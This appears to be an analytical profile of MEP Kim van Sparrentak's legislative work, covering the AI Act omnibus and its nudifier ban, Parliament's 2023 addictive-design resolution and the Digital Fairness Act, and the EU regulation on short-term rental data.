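The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, and these must give protection consistent with the AI Act. The other product laws stay on the first list, but the Commission must decide by August 2027 where their requirements are strong enough to replace parts of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council can veto its decisions. The EPP therefore got less than it wanted in May, but some of the argument over duplicate rules will continue.

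The law also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only assists users or improves a product's performance will not count as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Developers who decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk must still register it, although the Commission proposed dropping this requirement. They no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. They must keep their full assessment, and regulators can request it. A journalist or a person refused a benefit can see that a developer claimed an exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim was justified.

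### What the nudifier ban covers

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. According to The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026), Europe already had rules against making and sharing sexual material without consent, but this was the first to target AI platforms.

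The ban does not cover cartoons or partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. A tool that turns a photograph of a clothed woman into one of her in a bikini would therefore usually be allowed under this rule, even if the picture humiliated her. Gregorová said in June that more AI images now showed women "being abused, restrained or degraded". The ban covers such images only if they also show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity.

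A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make the prohibited material. It can also break the ban by offering a general image generator if users can produce such images repeatedly and predictably without significant technical changes to the system. This applies only if the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

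These safeguards could include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and filtering what it produces. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the risk. An image generator does not automatically become illegal because one user gets around them with an elaborate trick. But if the company learns about the trick and does nothing, it may lose the protection its safeguards gave it.

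This leaves regulators with a lot to decide. Gregorová said in March that companies would have to take "all necessary measures", which is stricter than the final wording. Models that people can download and run themselves will probably be the hardest cases, because the developer cannot easily update every copy. Under the law, that difficulty affects which corrections count as reasonable, and a developer might not be held responsible if someone makes major technical changes to remove the safeguards.

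The ban also applies to organisations that deliberately use AI to make the prohibited material, but the AI Act does not cover purely private use. A pupil who uses an app to digitally undress a classmate would fall under criminal law, while the company that supplied the app could face a fine under the AI Act. This fits van Sparrentak's stated aim of ending "easy access" to such tools. The Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban for AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X.

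### A Green win or a rollback?

Van Sparrentak said in June that her side had kept "the deregulation attempts by Big Tech to a minimum". The digital rights network EDRi had urged Parliament to reject the deal, and its *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) called the deal a rollback of safeguards that had not yet started to apply. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* made the same criticism as part of a joint analysis by nine organisations.

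They were partly judging the deal from different starting points. Compared with what the Commission proposed and the EPP wanted, it was a fairly good result for the Greens. It kept the registration duty, set firm dates and exempted one group of products instead of many. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that DIGITALEUROPE, which had wanted more, called it a "missed opportunity" for medical device manufacturers. Compared with the 2024 Act, however, the deal clearly weakened the rules on high-risk AI. People will wait longer for protection when such AI is used at work, in public services or by the police, and the public database will contain less information.

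EDRi also worried that safety rules for machinery would miss harms to workers, such as excessive monitoring or an unreasonable pace of work. The AI Act's separate high-risk category for employment should still cover some of these harms. But the new requirements for machinery will concern health and safety, so the worry is reasonable where a machine's software affects workers but falls outside the employment category.

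The rights groups' criticism of the nudifier ban was weaker. They recognised that the harm was severe, but objected to adding prohibitions to a supposedly technical law when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans. The Commission had missed the first deadline under that procedure, so waiting for it could have taken a long time. AlgorithmWatch itself had strongly supported the addition in April, in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026). The groups were more persuasive in criticising negotiators for leaving out a ban on emotion recognition against migrants, which the Act still allows.

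Van Sparrentak's reference to "Big Tech" also simplifies which companies wanted which changes. The omnibus did not delay the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more power over AI systems built on those models. The fight over product rules mostly concerned European manufacturers, as she acknowledged in April when she blamed "a handful of German companies" as well as the technology lobby.

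## Leading Parliament on addictive design and short-term rentals

As rapporteur on addictive design and short-term rentals, van Sparrentak wrote Parliament's first drafts, whereas on the AI Act she negotiated over other members' drafts.

### How apps hold attention

Many apps have no stopping point, unlike a newspaper, or television when broadcasts ended each night. Endless scroll loads new posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the feed, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it. Notifications bring back people who have already left.

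Other techniques rely on uncertainty or social pressure. Refreshing a feed only sometimes brings up something interesting, and the unpredictable reward keeps people trying. Van Sparrentak compared this to a slot machine in her speech before the plenary vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Conception addictive des services en ligne et protection des consommateurs* (2023). A read receipt shows the sender that a message has been seen, which makes it awkward not to answer. A "streak" counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets if they miss one.

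Her report led to the European Parliament's 2023 resolution *Addictive design of online services and consumer protection*, which covers all of these, along with personalised recommendations. The resolution applies the term "addictive design" to games, streaming services and online shops as well as social media.

### The evidence of harm

In the resolution, MEPs linked problematic smartphone or internet use to depression, anxiety, poor sleep, eating disorders and compulsive buying. They cited research finding that one in four children and young people use their phones in a way that resembles addiction. They also cited studies associating intensive social media use with attention problems and less grey matter in parts of the brain.

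Van Sparrentak told Parliament that 16- to 24-year-olds spend an average of seven hours a day on their phones. The resolution gives that figure for time online on any device, and it comes from a worldwide rather than a European average of internet users.

The case for regulation depends on two claims, that these designs make people use apps more than they want to and that the extra use harms them. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had Netflix users turn off autoplay and found that they watched less. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

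The second step is harder to establish. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, cites research that links each extra hour of daily social media use to a 13 per cent higher risk of depression. But unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more, and hours of use don't show which feature caused the harm. In December 2023, the month of Parliament's vote, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Social media could still badly affect some teenagers without changing the average much.

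Geert Bourgeois, a Flemish conservative, made a similar point in the committee amendments published in September 2023. He wanted the text to acknowledge that effects on mental health are difficult to isolate. The resolution omits that wording but calls for more research several times. In her speech, Van Sparrentak said "potentially" before depression and anxiety but stated the effect on attention span and brain development as fact.

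### What Parliament asked for

Her July 2023 draft was blunter than the adopted text. *EU lawmaker points to mental health risks for online services' addictive design* (Tar, 2023) reports that the draft named YouTube, Netflix and Spotify as using "psychological tricks". The adopted text names no platform. Two liberal MEPs proposed removing dating apps from the list of services, and the adopted text leaves them out. Where the draft said services "are" designed to keep people online, two EPP members proposed "can be", and the adopted text says "may be". The draft told the Commission to "urgently close" gaps in the law, while the adopted text asks it to "urgently assess and, where appropriate, close" them.

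In the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to assess and prohibit harmful techniques that existing law does not cover, such as endless scroll, default autoplay, constant notifications and read receipts. It demanded a "right not to be disturbed", under which all attention-seeking features would be off until the user turned them on. It also asked the Commission to consider reversing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that a suspect feature was not addictive. Companies constantly test designs on their users, and MEPs wanted authorities to see the results.

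Greens/EFA's *MEPs vote to end endless scrolling* presented the ban and the reversed burden of proof as part of the report. This slightly overstates the report, since Parliament wanted an assessment before any ban and only asked the Commission to "consider" reversing the burden of proof.

The internal market committee adopted the report on 25 October 2023 by 38 votes to 0, with 1 abstention. The roll call in the committee's report, published by the European Parliament (2023), shows support from the Left to the far right. Arba Kokalari, van Sparrentak's opponent on the AI omnibus in 2026, voted for it. The full Parliament adopted it on 12 December by 545 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *New EU rules needed to address digital addiction*.

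Van Sparrentak told the Dutch Design Foundation that the colleagues she had to convince saw the problem in their own grandchildren, and that this outweighed intense lobbying. That may well partly explain these majorities. The softer wording must have helped too, and a non-binding report is much easier to support than a law.

### Self-discipline and the advertising model

After the plenary vote, van Sparrentak said that "no self-discipline can beat Big Tech's tricks" because companies employ "armies of designers and psychologists". A company can test many versions of a feature and keep whichever holds people longest, usually without users knowing, and users have only willpower to resist it. She therefore argued in her draft that time limits were not enough, and the resolution describes them as shifting responsibility onto the individual. MEPs accepted parental controls, but only as a complement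 to companies' responsibility to protect children.

Taken literally, her claim is too absolute. In the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, people who could limit their own future screen time used their phones substantially less. But they needed a tool for setting those limits, so the result fits her wider view that design matters more than willpower.

In the European Parliament's *New EU rules needed to make digital platforms less addictive*, she said that the EU already has strong health rules for food, alcohol and tobacco. Food is the best comparison of the three, because tobacco harms people when they use it as intended, whereas social media, according to the resolution, also helps people learn and stay in touch. Food law mostly controls what goes into the product rather than whether people consume it, and MEPs similarly wanted to regulate particular features, not "the media or devices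 as such".

Van Sparrentak objects more fundamentally to how the companies make money. The longer people stay on a service that sells advertising, the more ads it can show and the more data it can collect. She told Parliament it was time to act against Big Tech's "toxic business models". She also complained to the Dutch Design Foundation that "the best people work at Google and Meta", improving their "advertising engines", when they could be working on climate change or poverty.

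But advertising cannot be the whole explanation. Netflix used autoplay when all its revenue came from subscriptions, because a subscriber who watches a lot is less likely to cancel. Parliament accepts in the resolution that subscription services may have addictive features too. The resolution also doesn't seek to restrict advertising itself, so a platform could do everything Parliament asked and still sell its users' attention, though it would have less to sell.

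DOT Europe, a trade association for internet companies, objected to her draft in September 2023. Its paper *The INI on Addictive Design* welcomed the discussion but complained that the draft overlooked important aspects and stakeholders, and that two months was too short for an effective debate. The complaint about stakeholders has some basis. Van Sparrentak's voluntary list of those who gave her information for the draft includes the consumer organisation BEUC, the World Health Organization, a Utrecht professor and several digital rights groups, but no company or trade association. The complaint about time is weaker, because the report imposed no duties and companies had years to argue before the Commission proposed any.

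### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission was already reviewing consumer law when van Sparrentak published her draft, and Tar reported at the time that it was considering a Digital Fairness Act. Her report therefore did not start the process, but it gave the Commission a large parliamentary majority to cite. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a history of the file, lists the resolution among Parliament's calls for action.

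The review concluded in 2024 that consumers faced several problems online, including addictive design. A public consultation followed in 2025. According to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*, 72 per cent of respondents wanted new binding rules. They were not a representative sample, because many had come through a campaign by video game players. Platforms including TikTok saw little need for new rules.

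Early on, the Commission leaned towards letting users switch features off. Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, the head of its consumer law unit, called this "a real possibility" in early 2025, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At an event reported by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, she said the Commission should generally avoid bans, except perhaps for minors.

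The proposals of autumn 2026 follow that line. On 17 September the Commission presented the KIDS Act, which would bar under-13s from social media and limit 13- and 14-year-olds to an hour a day, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also ban addictive features for children. The Digital Fairness Act, which followed on 11 November, would require companies to let adults turn such features off, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

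| Parliament's 2023 resolution | The Commission's 2026 proposals |
|---|---|
| Assess and prohibit harmful addictive techniques | A ban for children; adults can switch the features off |
| Attention-seeking features off until the user turns them on | Features on until the user turns them off |
| Continuing to scroll counts as a consumer's "transactional decision" | Continuing to use a service counts as one |
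| All consumers are potentially vulnerable online | "Vulnerable" consumers remain a separate group, with a wider definition |

The third row is the closest match, but it is poor evidence of van Sparrentak's influence, because MEPs had taken the point from the Commission's own guidance. The point matters legally because, if continuing to scroll is a decision, consumer law can apply to a design that distorts it even when the user buys nothing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcomed the clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026).

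*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create obligations. Van Sparrentak helped make the term familiar in Brussels, but the Commission decided against her on the most important choice in her report, whether the features should be on or off by default.

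She will negotiate the Digital Fairness Act for Greens/EFA. In committee on 9 November, she warned of a "historic mistake" and said that technology companies had wanted exactly this opt-out. She predicted a new "stupid cookie banner", with people having to choose which features to refuse on every site. Digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen responded to the call for a wider ban by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks in exercise or language-learning apps.

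Van Sparrentak's point about defaults is stronger than her point about cookie banners. Most people keep default settings, so an opt-out will probably change much less than an opt-in. But cookie banners result from an opt-in rule. Websites need consent before they place most tracking cookies, so they keep asking for it. Apps could pester users in the same way to turn autoplay back on. Her version would need a limit on such requests, which the proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces might provide.

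In December 2026 the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. Meanwhile, Gore-Langton (2026) reported on 2 November in *Banning the infinite scroll* that Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch MP from van Sparrentak's party, was submitting a bill to treat manipulative features such as endless scroll as unfair commercial practices.

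Meanwhile, the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scroll and autoplay breach the Digital Services Act, which predates the 2023 report, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026 European lawmakers demanded that it also force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms, as reported in AFP's *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children* (2026). Neither of these later steps depended on van Sparrentak's report. If the TikTok finding stands, the gap in the law was smaller than MEPs thought in 2023, at least for the largest platforms. Games, streaming services and most online shops would still need new rules.

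### From the housing report to a law on holiday lets

Van Sparrentak's work on rentals began with an own-initiative report on affordable housing (procedure 2019/2187), which Parliament adopted in January 2021 by 352 votes to 179, with 152 abstentions. It called for an end to homelessness in the EU by 2030. It also argued that the growth of holiday lets was taking homes off the market and pushing up prices, and asked the Commission to make rental platforms share data with authorities.

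Many cities already limited holiday letting but could not enforce the limits. Listings often left out the exact address, and only the platform knew how many nights the owner had let the flat. Parliament had wanted the Digital Services Act to solve this. The Commission instead proposed a separate regulation in November 2022 (procedure 2022/0358), and van Sparrentak became its rapporteur. In this case, a request in one of her reports became law, though she shares credit for the idea with cities, which had also lobbied for the data.

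Parliament approved the result, Regulation (EU) 2024/1028, on 29 February 2024 by 493 votes to 14, with 33 abstentions. Airbnb also welcomed it, since one set of European rules is easier to follow than different demands from every city.

Suppose a woman wants to let her flat through Airbnb in a city that requires registration and allows 30 nights of holiday letting a year. She first fills in an online form with her identity, the address, the number of guests and whether the flat is her main home. She receives a registration number immediately, and the authority can check her answers afterwards.

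Airbnb must ask a host whether her flat is in an area with a registration scheme. If it is, she has to enter her registration number before the listing can appear, and Airbnb must display the number. The company must also make regular random checks of hosts' declarations and report problems to the authorities.

Every month, Airbnb sends the host's registration number, the address, the listing's web link, and the nights and guests booked to a single national entry point, which makes them available to the city. If the host also uses Booking.com, the city can add up the nights from both platforms. If the total is 45, it can penalise her under its own rules. If her registration details turn out to be false, the authority can suspend the number and order platforms to remove the listing.

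The regulation leaves limits on holiday lets to cities and national governments, which still decide whether to require permits, cap the number of nights or close a neighbourhood to new rentals. EU law requires such restrictions to be justified and proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2020 that a housing shortage can justify them. Registration schemes are also optional, but a place without one does not receive the monthly data. Issuing registration numbers automatically is convenient for honest hosts, but it also lets an illegal flat operate until an official looks at the file.

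The rules began to apply on 20 May 2026, too recently to judge their effect on rents. Spain had started earlier with a national register, and in September 2025 prime minister Pedro Sánchez announced that platforms would have to remove more than 53,000 tourist flats that had failed registration. Removing a listing is only the first step towards what van Sparrentak wanted in 2021. The owner may sell the flat, leave it empty or let it to tourists some other way, so only some of these homes will go to long-term tenants.
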